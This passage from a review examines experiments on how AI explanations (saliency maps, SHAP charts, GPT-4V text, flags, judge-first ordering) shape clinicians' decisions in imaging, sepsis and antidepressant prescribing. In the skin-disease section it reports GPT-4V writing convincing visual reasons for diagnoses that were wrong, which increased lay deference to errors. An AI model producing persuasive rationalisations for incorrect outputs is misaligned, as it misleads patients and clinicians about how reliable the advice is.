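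Two cases came without AI predictions, to measure unaided accuracy. Three came with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model deliberately made systematically biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with image-based explanations.

Participants were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

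| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, with an interval of −2.7 to 7.2. They could therefore have made performance slightly worse or recovered more than half of the loss. Even at the top of that interval, clinicians would have done better with no AI than with the biased model and its explanations.

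These figures also suggest how rare biased predictions must be for the AI to do more good than harm. If a share p of patients received biased predictions, the AI without explanations would break even when 2.9 × (1 − p) = 11.3 × p, or when p is about 20%. With explanations, the break-even share is about 33%. The AI might therefore be able to make slightly more biased predictions with explanations before it does net harm, but the two estimates are too imprecise to rely on the difference.

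A hospital can't rely on clinicians to notice this kind of bias. Suppose a model has learned that old people with breathing trouble usually have pneumonia, and overestimates the chance of it in every patient over 80. An X-ray contains many clues to age, such as thin bones and a hardened aorta, the body's main artery. The map might highlight the middle of the chest, where the aorta is but where signs of heart and lung disease also appear. A clinician would have to think of age as an explanation to recognise the bias, and would probably have to see the same pattern in several patients.

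### Four displays for skin disease

Xu and colleagues compared four ways of displaying an AI's output. One gave only the prediction and its confidence, and the other three added a Grad-CAM saliency map, similar images, or a short explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process pictures. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one display, and participants made two decisions about each of 12 images. The researchers also varied whether participants judged the image before or after seeing the AI's output. Deference to the AI was more common in most groups that saw the output first.

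The experiments ran between March and September 2024, and the figures here come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Zewe's MIT News article on the published version, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes the same overall pattern. The gains of 25.8% and 17.7% that DHInsights reported, mentioned earlier, are the preprint's figures for physicians, in percentage points.

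In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether a picture showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. In the second, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for a skin condition from a photograph, with no history or examination. The AI was right on about 79% of those images. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The columns for physicians combine all cases.

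| Display | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, first diagnosis | Physicians, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| With saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Among lay people, every kind of explanation increased the benefit of correct predictions and the harm of wrong ones by almost the same proportion. The AI would have to be right 63% of the time for the bare prediction to neither raise nor lower their accuracy, and about 61% of the time with any of the explanations. So the explanations made people follow the AI more without making them much better at telling when to follow it. Overall accuracy rose most with the written explanations (7.7 points, against 4.8 with the bare prediction),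 but only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

The evidence is clearest for the written explanations. After statistical adjustment, they widened the gap between right and wrong predictions by 11.3 points compared with showing the prediction alone (95% interval 1.0 to 21.6). The differences for saliency maps and similar images could be due to chance.

A separate network made the diagnoses that GPT-4V explained. The software then sent GPT-4V each picture and its diagnosis and asked for visible reasons for the diagnosis. GPT-4V produced reasons even when the diagnosis was wrong. In one example, the network had mistaken an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation noted that the mole's two halves didn't match. This made the diagnosis seem plausible but didn't show how the network had reached it.

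Lay people couldn't compensate by judging the quality of the explanation. When the AI was right, written explanations helped them more than maps or similar images did, even among explanations dermatologists had rated poor. The ratings were uncertain, because the three dermatologists agreed only moderately about which explanations were correct.

Plausible supporting evidence may sway physicians too. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, those who thought CORA's citations supported its answer were less likely to resist wrong advice.

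### How resilient the physicians were

The physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment seemed to respond differently from the lay people. The accuracy of their first diagnosis improved most with the bare prediction and least with the written explanation, but the difference of 8.1 points could easily be due to chance (95% interval −4.4 to 20.7). The ranking also depends on the scoring, since the saliency map did best when any of the three diagnoses counted. The experiment had only about 19 physicians for each of the eight combinations of display and order, so it could not rank the displays reliably.

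The more important claim is that wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. In Zewe's article, lead author Orson Xu says this is because physicians have usually formed their own view and can test the explanation against what they know, whereas a lay person may base their view on the explanation.

The experiment doesn't strongly support this. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If they were about as accurate on the images that the AI got wrong, following it every time could have lowered their accuracy on those images by at most about 11.5 points. Usually they would have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, which would not have changed their score. The lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could drop much more.

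Xu and colleagues tried to address this by giving the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. They classed participants as deferential if those participants were right only on images where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0).

But this definition doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. Someone who ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each image correctly would get two difficult images wrong 78% of the time, and could count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI's output. People who know less dermatology may defer more, but this measure would make them look deferential even if they didn't.

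The written explanations may also have helped physicians judge when they were likely to be right. Without AI, physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With the written explanations the correlation was 0.49, and Xu and colleagues report that this advantage remained when the AI was wrong. Physicians who can tell when they may be wrong can ask a dermatologist. Physicians in the experiment were asked about referral, but the correlation alone doesn't show that they would have referred the right patients.

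### Explanations in a specialist's own terms

One possible remedy is to replace vague coloured patches with findings that specialists already use. In dermatology, one AI explains a melanoma diagnosis as a dermatologist might, by naming the lesion's suspicious features and where they are. In an eye-tracking experiment published in 2025, dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 2.8 percentage points higher with these explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone.

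The explanation itself, not just the AI, produced that improvement. But an average gain can come from accepting more good advice, rejecting more bad advice, or both. The eye movements suggest that dermatologists examined the cases where they disagreed with the AI. They fixed their eyes on more points in those cases, and when the lesion was complicated, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. Catching an error takes effort, but dermatologists can make the effort and still miss it. In earlier work, dermatologists had more trust and confidence with such explanations, but Xu and colleagues cite it as another case in which diagnostic performance did not differ significantly between displays.

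Ewals and colleagues tried a similar idea with lung nodules. Twenty radiologists from seven Dutch medical centres each read seven CT scans, first alone and then with the nodules the AI had marked, its classification of each as benign or malignant, and its confidence. Half the radiologists also saw each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location. These features were meant to explain the classification, but two radiologists had supplied them by hand.

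Trust in the AI fell significantly among the radiologists who saw the features (p = 0.02). Ewals and colleagues think this was because the features did not consistently support the AI's estimate of cancer. For example, a radiologist would have reason to doubt a high estimate for a nodule described as small and smooth. If so, the features gave radiologists grounds for doubt that they would not have had from the prediction alone. But the number of changes radiologists made to their assessments did not differ significantly between the groups. Across both groups, they changed their estimate of cancer in 32 of 140 assessments and their advice on follow-up in 12. All seven patients had lung cancer, so the experiment could not test whether the features helped radiologists reassure healthy people.

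Clinicians like explanations more than these results suggest. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiologists to judge how far lung cancer had spread on three scans each. The AI recommendations were mock-ups, and the researchers altered one for each radiologist to create a disagreement. Each radiologist then saw three kinds of explanation, one per scan. The first was a heat map, a local explanation of the result for that patient. The other two, a plot of patterns in the training data and a decision tree, were global explanations of how the system worked in general.

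All ten radiologists said they would be more likely to adopt the AI with heat maps than without any explanation, and six ranked heat maps first. They trusted the decision tree most because it resembled clinical reasoning. Yet only one radiologist changed a staging decision after seeing an explanation. All ten also co-wrote the paper, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what other radiologists would think.

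The 2026 review of medical imaging found that only eight of its 51 studies had a low risk of bias, and some of those eight also measured opinions instead of decisions. In one, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations as understandable and trustworthy, but the survey did not test whether the maps improved their diagnoses. In another, 118 people preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of saliency map. A counterfactual image shows how the patient's picture would have had to differ for the AI to give another answer, for instance an X-ray with a hazy patch removed, so it comes closer to a reason than a coloured area does. The participants were not experts, however, and the result concerns their understanding, trust and satisfaction.

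### What a clinician can check

A saliency map can help a clinician correct an error only if the map reflects what influenced the network and the error puts the bright area somewhere unexpected. The clinician must also know which part of the image a sound prediction would draw on, notice the mismatch, and then find a better answer. If the bright area is on the right organ despite the error, the map will not reveal the error.

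Misplaced maps also have to be much more common among wrong predictions than among right ones. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases. The bright area is clearly misplaced in 40% of the wrong cases and 20% of the right ones, and clinicians notice half of the misplaced maps. They will distrust 4 wrong predictions and 8 right ones. For most of the distrusted predictions to be wrong with this AI, misplaced maps would have to be more than four times as common among wrong predictions as among right ones.

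The first Ulster University study suggests this is a practical problem. Radiographers often disagreed with the AI's maps even though its answers nearly always matched their majority opinion, so their disagreement with a map was probably a poor sign that the answer was wrong.

A mark is much more useful when the clinician can check the finding directly. If a box surrounds a suspected fracture, the radiologist can zoom in, look for a break in the bone, and judge it without knowing how the network found it. The same is true of a growth in the bowel or a nodule in the lung. In these cases, the mark mainly helps clinicians catch what they missed, rather than catch the AI's errors. PRAIM's alerts worked this way, by sending radiologists back to a marked area they had judged normal.

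Checking the marked region can also expose a false alarm, such as a supposed nodule that is actually a blood vessel. It doesn't reveal disease that the AI failed to mark, and an image with no boxes may discourage clinicians from searching, as missing alerts did in the prescribing experiment. It also doesn't settle what a visible finding means, since a radiologist can confirm that a nodule exists without being able to tell whether it is cancer.

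This distinction may explain much of the mixed evidence. Arrows helped physicians find abnormalities on chest X-rays, where finding them is part of the task. In a photograph of a single mole, everybody already knows where to look, so a patch of colour over the mole adds little. In the respiratory failure experiment, the hard part was deciding which disease had affected the lungs, and knowing the location alone is rarely enough to tell. However, the experiments also differed in their participants, the AI they used and the quality of the marks.

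Research on products for everyday use has barely begun to examine how explanations of AI predictions affect clinicians' decisions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review of AI for imaging at the bedside or in the clinic, found that 15 of 20 studies did not mention explanations. Three used them only during development, and two showed them to clinical users, one as heat maps and the other as boxes with confidence scores. None tested whether users understood the explanations or changed their decisions in response.

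A better experiment would vary the prediction and the mark separately. Clinicians would first commit to an answer, then see a right or wrong prediction with a well-placed mark, a misplaced mark or no mark. If marks help clinicians judge the AI, well-placed ones should increase switches from wrong answers to right ones without increasing switches from right to wrong. If marks only make predictions more persuasive, both kinds of switch will become more common, and a misplaced mark may persuade nearly as well as an accurate one.

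## Showing the health-record data behind a prediction

Many clinical predictions come from the numbers in a health record rather than from an image. For these, the display can list the measurements behind the prediction and show how much each one raised or lowered it, which researchers call feature attribution. *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation* cites research in which clinicians considered it critical to have a report of the most influential features, because they could compare it with their own reasoning. That comparison is useful only if they know what the numbers mean.

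### How Shapley values divide up a risk

The most common method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), assigns each feature, such as lactate or heart rate, a share of the difference between this patient's prediction and the average one. It calculates the shares with a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

The effect of one feature can depend on which others the model already has. The method therefore starts with no information about the patient, adds the features one at a time and records how much each addition changes the prediction. It does this for every possible order and takes the average. For feature i out of n features:

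φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of features that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the model's output when given only those features. The sum covers every such set. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change in the model's output when i is added to S. The Shapley value φᵢ is therefore the average change in output from adding feature i, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added.

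The software often does this on the log-odds scale (the natural logarithm of the odds), where adding a number multiplies the odds. Suppose the average risk of sepsis is 5%, which is −2.94 in log-odds. A patient has a fast pulse and a high level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Lactate adds 0.9, heart rate 0.4 and age 0.2:

−2.94 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2 = −1.44, or a risk of 19%

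Each of these figures is an average over the possible orders in which the features can be added. Suppose a high lactate raises the predicted risk more when the pulse is also fast. Lactate might then add 0.7 if it enters before heart rate and 1.1 if it enters after. Each happens in three of the six possible orders, so the average is 0.9. Heart rate adds 0.2 before lactate and 0.6 after, which averages 0.4, and age adds 0.2 in any order. With 40 features there are more than 10⁴⁷ orders, so the software has to use a shortcut or a sample.

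A bar chart of these values is easy to misread. A contribution of 0.9 raises a 5% risk to about 12% but a 50% risk to 71%, and the bar is the same length for both. The length also depends on which patients are used to calculate the average. A pulse of 110 is unusual on a surgical ward but ordinary in intensive care, so the same patient can have a long bar for heart rate when compared with surgical patients and a short one when compared with intensive care patients.

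### Causes, duplicates and missing tests

If you take lactate's 0.9 off the total, the risk falls from 19% to about 9%. A clinician might conclude that lowering the patient's lactate would halve her risk, but the list doesn't support that. The model has learned that patients with high lactate more often turn out to have sepsis. Clearing the lactate from her blood without treating the infection would lower the displayed risk and leave her just as ill. (Nobody makes this mistake about age.)

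Treatments in the record can be even more misleading. If doctors give antibiotics to the patients they are most worried about, a model may learn that antibiotics are associated with sepsis, and the list will show antibiotics as raising the risk.

Counterfactual explanations, like the X-ray with a hazy patch removed, can also use numbers from the record, and they suggest causation more directly. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), an interview study with cardiovascular staff, reports that many participants found such explanations valuable in concept. It warns that before anyone uses them to plan care, they need careful interpretation and limits on which changes count as feasible.

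Correlated inputs distort the list in another way. Suppose three blood measurements carry the same information, so whichever enters first adds 0.9 to the prediction and the other two add nothing. Each enters before the other two in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 0.3. Heart rate, at 0.4, then ranks first, even though the three measurements together contribute 0.9. Removing an input can also require the software to fill in values from other patients, which may produce impossible combinations, such as a mean blood pressure above the systolic pressure. The model was never trained on such patients, but its predictions for them still count toward the average.

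Missing tests can make the display misleading because doctors order tests selectively. If nobody has measured a patient's lactate, the software may fill in a typical value, and the list may then show a "normal" lactate lowering her risk. Another model may treat the absence of the test as a good sign, since untested patients are usually well. A doctor reassured by that entry is relying on their own decision not to order the test. The display should at least mark which values were measured.

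Checking the arithmetic can't reveal any of these problems, because the contributions always add up to the model's output, whether it is right or wrong. If a model predicts a 30% risk for patients at a new hospital when their actual risk is 15%, the contributions will still add up to 30%.

### An early success in anaesthesia

*Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2018), the first well-known test with clinicians, reported that anaesthetists were better at anticipating dangerous falls in a patient's blood oxygen when a system showed them the risk and the factors contributing to it. Because they saw the two together, the risk figure alone might have helped as much. Anticipating a fall is also only a step towards preventing one. The system was not yet in use, and the University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable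 machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) says the team planned to refine it further before it reached operating rooms.

Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, found that SHAP had become the dominant way to explain predictions in anesthesiology, but that the models remained largely unadopted at the bedside. They list the lack of prospective evidence and of a standard way to evaluate explanations among the critical gaps.

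A study of sore throats suggests that an AI's predictions may prompt extra testing, with or without a list of feature contributions. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants using the Centor score, a simple clinical checklist, recommended a confirmatory test for an average of 30% of the patients without strep throat. The figure was 51% when the AI's prediction came with feature contributions and 45% when the display gave the AI's general performance instead, but the differences between the AI displays could be due to chance.

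### Sepsis treatment: partial acceptance

Treatment advice is harder to study than diagnosis because experts often disagree about the right answer. Two experiments from 2023 used the same kind of model, the AI Clinician, which was trained on the records of intensive care patients with sepsis. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results, then recommends for each group the doses of fluid and vasopressor that it estimates will most reduce deaths.

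In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while making treatment decisions for four patients drawn from real records. Each clinician saw one case without AI, one with a written recommendation, one with a recommendation and a SHAP chart, and one with a recommendation and a ranking of alternative treatments. The researchers chose cases in which the AI's advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

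Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 1.43) with the SHAP chart than with the written recommendation alone. They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher (0.51 to 1.66). They always saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity may explain part of these increases.

They chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, and clinicians without AI chose it 33% of the time. But there were only 24 decisions per display, and the 95% interval around 42% runs from about 24% to 61%, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the chart.

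The recordings are more informative than the percentages. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, three accepted or rejected its advice as a whole, and two accepted some part of it every time. The other 12 did what the researchers call negotiating. One agreed with the AI about starting a vasopressor but added some fluid. Another would have given fluid first and started the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient didn't respond. A third had already decided to give fluid and was happy to use the AI's recommended amount. If a study recorded only whether the clinician's treatment matched the AI's, the first two decisions would look like rejections.

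The study could not show whether negotiation helped these patients, because the cases had no agreed right answer. A later experiment by the same group, which had expert ratings for every plan, suggests that negotiation can help.

The chart also didn't explain why a particular treatment suited the patient's group, which was what clinicians wanted to know. It showed only why the patient belonged in that group. One clinician rejected a recommendation because they couldn't see why a low blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, would favour fluid over vasopressors. Even the AI's sorting was explained only indirectly, because the researchers had trained a separate model to predict membership of each group and applied SHAP to that model. They preferred this combination to others partly because its explanations made more clinical sense. That is a reasonable way to choose a readable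 chart, but it doesn't show that the chart accurately reflects the AI.

Another clinician had assumed that the advice rested on central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and noticed that the chart didn't include it. The model may still have used it, because the chart listed only the five strongest features. Eleven of the clinicians said they would want a bedside assessment, such as an ultrasound scan, that no list of recorded data could replace.

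### Sepsis treatment: the size of the dose

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had more participants and measured decisions more finely, asking 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe exact doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, some with the AI's recommendation, and some with the recommendation and an explanation. The information shown for each patient varied between doctors, so the researchers could compare doses for the same patient.

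The AI's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose without advice. Adding the explanation made the shift 85 ml an hour. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. Showing other doctors' doses shifted the fluid dose by 70 ml an hour, but that could be due to chance. The study counted shifts in both directions as positive, and two groups of doctors will differ somewhat even if the advice has no effect. These figures are therefore better for comparing displays than for judging how strongly each one influenced the doctors.

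Doctors also spent about as long on each patient with the explanation (83 seconds) as without any advice (83 seconds) or with the AI's recommendation alone (79 seconds), so they may have read the explanation quickly or not at all.

The explanation was simpler than SHAP. It listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to their group's average, so it described what made the patient typical rather than what determined the dose. Several doctors said the choice of measurements made little physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues point out that a better explanation may not persuade clinicians, because an AI is most valuable when it finds patterns they don't know about, and those are the patterns they will find least plausible.

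The doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness averaged about 2 out of 5 and did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice, so asking them would not have revealed which of them the explanation influenced. Their general attitude to AI also did not predict whether they followed the advice.

Neither experiment can show whether following the AI was a good idea. Researchers can get around this by making some of the advice plainly dangerous. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2025), researchers simulated six sepsis cases with a mannequin and an experimenter who played the nurse asking for doses. In a pilot, doctors' judgements of which recommendations were safe agreed 93% with the researchers' judgements. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) describes a simulation that also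 included unsafe advice. Physicians changed their prescription after seeing the AI's suggestion in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Those whose first dose was far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation, so a hospital could not easily use unusual prescribing to identify the doctors vulnerable to unsafe advice.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) is the best test of whether explanations help clinicians reject bad treatment advice. In the study, 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored 24 treatments for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0).

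Each clinician made five choices without AI and 12 with it. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Some recommendations came with no explanation, and some with a placebo explanation that said only that the advice used the patient's diagnosis codes. Others listed four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation, or gave prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient who can't sleep.

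Without AI, the clinicians' average score was 0.357. The table gives their scores with it.

| Explanation | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice with a list of features produced the lowest score, significantly below the score without AI. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that such a list can make wrong advice more harmful, but the evidence does not establish this. The fair comparison is with wrong advice that had no explanation, and the score with the list was 0.036 lower, which was not a significant difference. Treating the two averages as independent, I get a 95% interval from a drop of about 0.10 to a gain of 0.03. The study does rule out a large protective effect fairly well.

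The list didn't help when the advice was correct either (0.397 with it, 0.394 without). Correct advice of any kind raised the average score only from 0.357 to 0.384, which could be due to chance. Over all 12 cases, clinicians averaged 0.356 with AI, but they would have scored 0.667 by accepting every recommendation.

In one case, the AI recommended venlafaxine for a patient whose heart disease made it a poor choice. A list of features can include the heart disease as a factor in the recommendation without showing that it is a reason to avoid the drug. A prescribing rule can include that warning. Clinicians who saw rules scored highest when the AI's advice was wrong, although again the difference could be due to chance.

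I have some doubts about the data. Jacobs and colleagues recruited over two days through social media and paid each participant with a $20 gift card. Participants who called themselves "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, not much more often than if they had picked from the 24 at random. The researchers take this as a sign that people who know the technology rely on it less, but it may equally mean that some of them were answering carelessly. Oddly, participants more familiar with machine learning also rated the recommendations as more helpful.

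### Trust is a different outcome

A main argument for explanations is that they increase clinicians' trust in AI. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies published up to March 2023, before either sepsis experiment appeared. Five found that explanations increased trust, two found they could increase or decrease it, and three found no clear effect. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

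Even if every study had found more trust, that would not show that clinicians were making better decisions, because trust scores do not measure whether following the AI helps or harms patients. One of the ten studies followed 41 doctors and pharmacists who used decision support for chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when they came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the wrong recommendations.

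Decisions can also improve without any change in trust. The review includes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which arrows on chest X-rays helped the physicians who were not radiologists but had no meaningful effect on their confidence in their own diagnoses. In another study in the review, 13 radiologists' confidence in their readings of knee images was not associated with their accuracy.

Interviews suggest why explanations often have so little effect. Doctors and pharmacists in cancer care told researchers that they skipped explanations that were long, repeated what they knew or slowed them down. Others used explanations mainly to confirm what they already thought. A doctor who suspects sepsis can nearly always find support for that suspicion in a list of five features.

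Newer research still concentrates on clinicians' opinions. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) compared SHAP with two alternatives for deciding which COVID-19 patients to admit, but it included ten clinicians, only two of whom volunteered to think aloud. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026) reports average ratings of 3.6 to 4.6 out of 5 from five clinicians. It states that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit and that the features might rank differently in another sample of patients. Many papers don't collect clinicians' opinions at all. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), for example, uses SHAP to explain its models but acknowledges that nobody tested how clinicians would understand or use the result.

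The cardiovascular staff in the 2026 interviews preferred SHAP to the other explanations, largely because they could read a bar chart at a glance, but some of them did not know what a SHAP value was. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* (2022), a study of software for patients with the nerve disease ALS, similarly concludes that clinicians don't understand SHAP values well enough without a verbal explanation.

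### Explanations in sentences

That is a reason to use words. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on* (2024) tested this on members of the public and medical students. It compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which hides one feature at a time and records how much the prediction changes. In the earlier example, hiding lactate would lower the log-odds by 1.1, heart rate by 0.6 and age by 0.2. These add up to 1.9, although the three features together raised the log-odds by only 1.5.

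Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more than SHAP. But when format was taken into account, Occlusion-1 was ahead only when it was shown as text and SHAP as a chart. Participants seem to have preferred the text rather than the method behind it. The experiment measured what participants thought they understood, so it doesn't show that text would help a clinician catch an error.

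Software could turn SHAP values into sentences before the current language models existed. The trust review describes one such system from 2022, which predicted resistant infections in intensive care. Its developers reported that clinicians trusted it more, but did not make clear how many clinicians they had asked or how they had measured trust.

A language model can explain the same data in a sentence that is easier to read than a bar chart, but the sentence can introduce a mistake. In "The risk is 19% because her lactate is high," the word "because" turns a statement about the model into one about the patient. "The model gives a higher risk to patients with a lactate like hers" is clumsier but accurate.

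A language model can also read the whole record and write its own reasons for the prediction. It might find a nurse's note about shivering that the risk model never had. The note could help the doctor as new evidence, but it wouldn't explain why the risk model predicted 19%. If the risk model is wrong, the language model may still find something in a long record to support the prediction, just as GPT-4V found visible reasons for mistaken skin diagnoses.

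There is little direct evidence on how such explanations affect clinicians. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers mostly assess whether a language model's diagnosis is correct and neglect how its explanation affects physicians' decisions. Until there are more tests, a hospital could require the software to link each sentence to the record entry it came from. The doctor could then open the note about shivering and see who wrote it and when. The link would expose an invented note, but the doctor would have to check the date to notice that a real note came from last week's admission and has nothing to do with today's fever.

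## Whether the clinician or the AI judges first

A doctor who sees a predicted sepsis risk of 19% before examining a patient may go looking for sepsis. If the doctor examines the patient first, the figure can be compared with an independent opinion, but the doctor may be reluctant to give that opinion up. A hospital can often change the order without changing the model or the wording of its output.

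### Four sequences

In an AI-first sequence, the clinician sees the AI's output before recording a judgement. Some systems show the output before the clinician starts on the case. Others show it next to the X-ray or the notes, so the clinician chooses when to look at it. In a clinician-first sequence, the clinician records a judgement, then sees the AI's output and can revise that judgement.

The software can also wait until the clinician has recorded an answer and show the AI's only if it differs. PRAIM's alerts partly worked this way, because they appeared only when a radiologist had called a mammogram normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious. Clinicians then don't have to read output that would change nothing. But they will learn that no message means the AI's answer matches theirs, which is false reassurance when both have missed the same cancer.

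### Anchoring on either answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate. When clinicians see the AI's answer first, it can become the anchor, which may be why most of Xu and colleagues' AI-first groups deferred more to the AI. A radiologist who has just read "probably benign" may search less carefully and interpret a doubtful shadow as harmless.

Clinicians who judge first can anchor on their own answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision, partly because of the effort they have put into it. People also tend to regret reversing a decision more than keeping it, even when the reversal led to a better outcome.

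Recording a judgement first should therefore reduce both harmful and helpful switches. The clinician in the earlier worked example was 84.4% accurate after accepting 60% of the AI's helpful suggestions and 30% of its harmful ones. If recording an answer first lowered both rates by 15 percentage points, accuracy would fall to 82.9%. With that 15-point drop in the helpful rate, accuracy would improve only if the harmful rate fell by more than 28 points.

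### Wrong suggestions beside the mammogram

In the experiment described earlier from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), radiologists rated mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. They could see a suggestion from an invented AI product when they chose a category.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
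|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had more than 15 years' experience on average. They did about as well as the others when the suggestion was right, so their experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

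The radiologists had AI suggestions for all 50 mammograms, so the experiment can't show how they would have rated the same images unaided. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder, though that is unlikely to explain a drop of 60 points. Dratsch and colleagues also had no group that rated the mammograms before seeing the suggestions, so it is unclear whether that order would reduce the influence of a wrong suggestion.

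*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. They were looking for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. On the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. These are too few readings to conclude that experience gives complete protection, especially as it did not in the mammography experiment.

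An AI can also mislead by marking nothing. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, describes a newer mammography study in which radiologists coped well with false flags, but warns that a missing flag may be more dangerous because it can make them search less. This is an argument for having the clinician judge first, since a radiologist who hasn't yet seen the AI's output has to search the whole image.

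### Flags before or after a provisional reading

Fogliato and colleagues tested whether it matters if the clinician or the AI judges first. They recruited 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present in each image. The AI gave a confidence figure for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the image, and eight saw it only after making a provisional reading.

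Radiologists who saw the output with the image marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% in the clinician-first group (p = 0.07). The flag's effect is clearer among findings with confidence figures close to the 60% threshold, because those just above and just below it differed little apart from the flag. Radiologists who saw the output with the image marked 48% of the findings just above the threshold as present and 20% of those just below. In the clinician-first group, the figures were 40% and 25%. Both groups read the same images, so the smaller gap in the clinician-first group suggests that the flag had more influence when radiologists saw it early.

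This anchoring occurred mostly on less serious findings. When the AI flagged a critical finding, one needing immediate care, the two groups marked it about equally often (67% and 65%).

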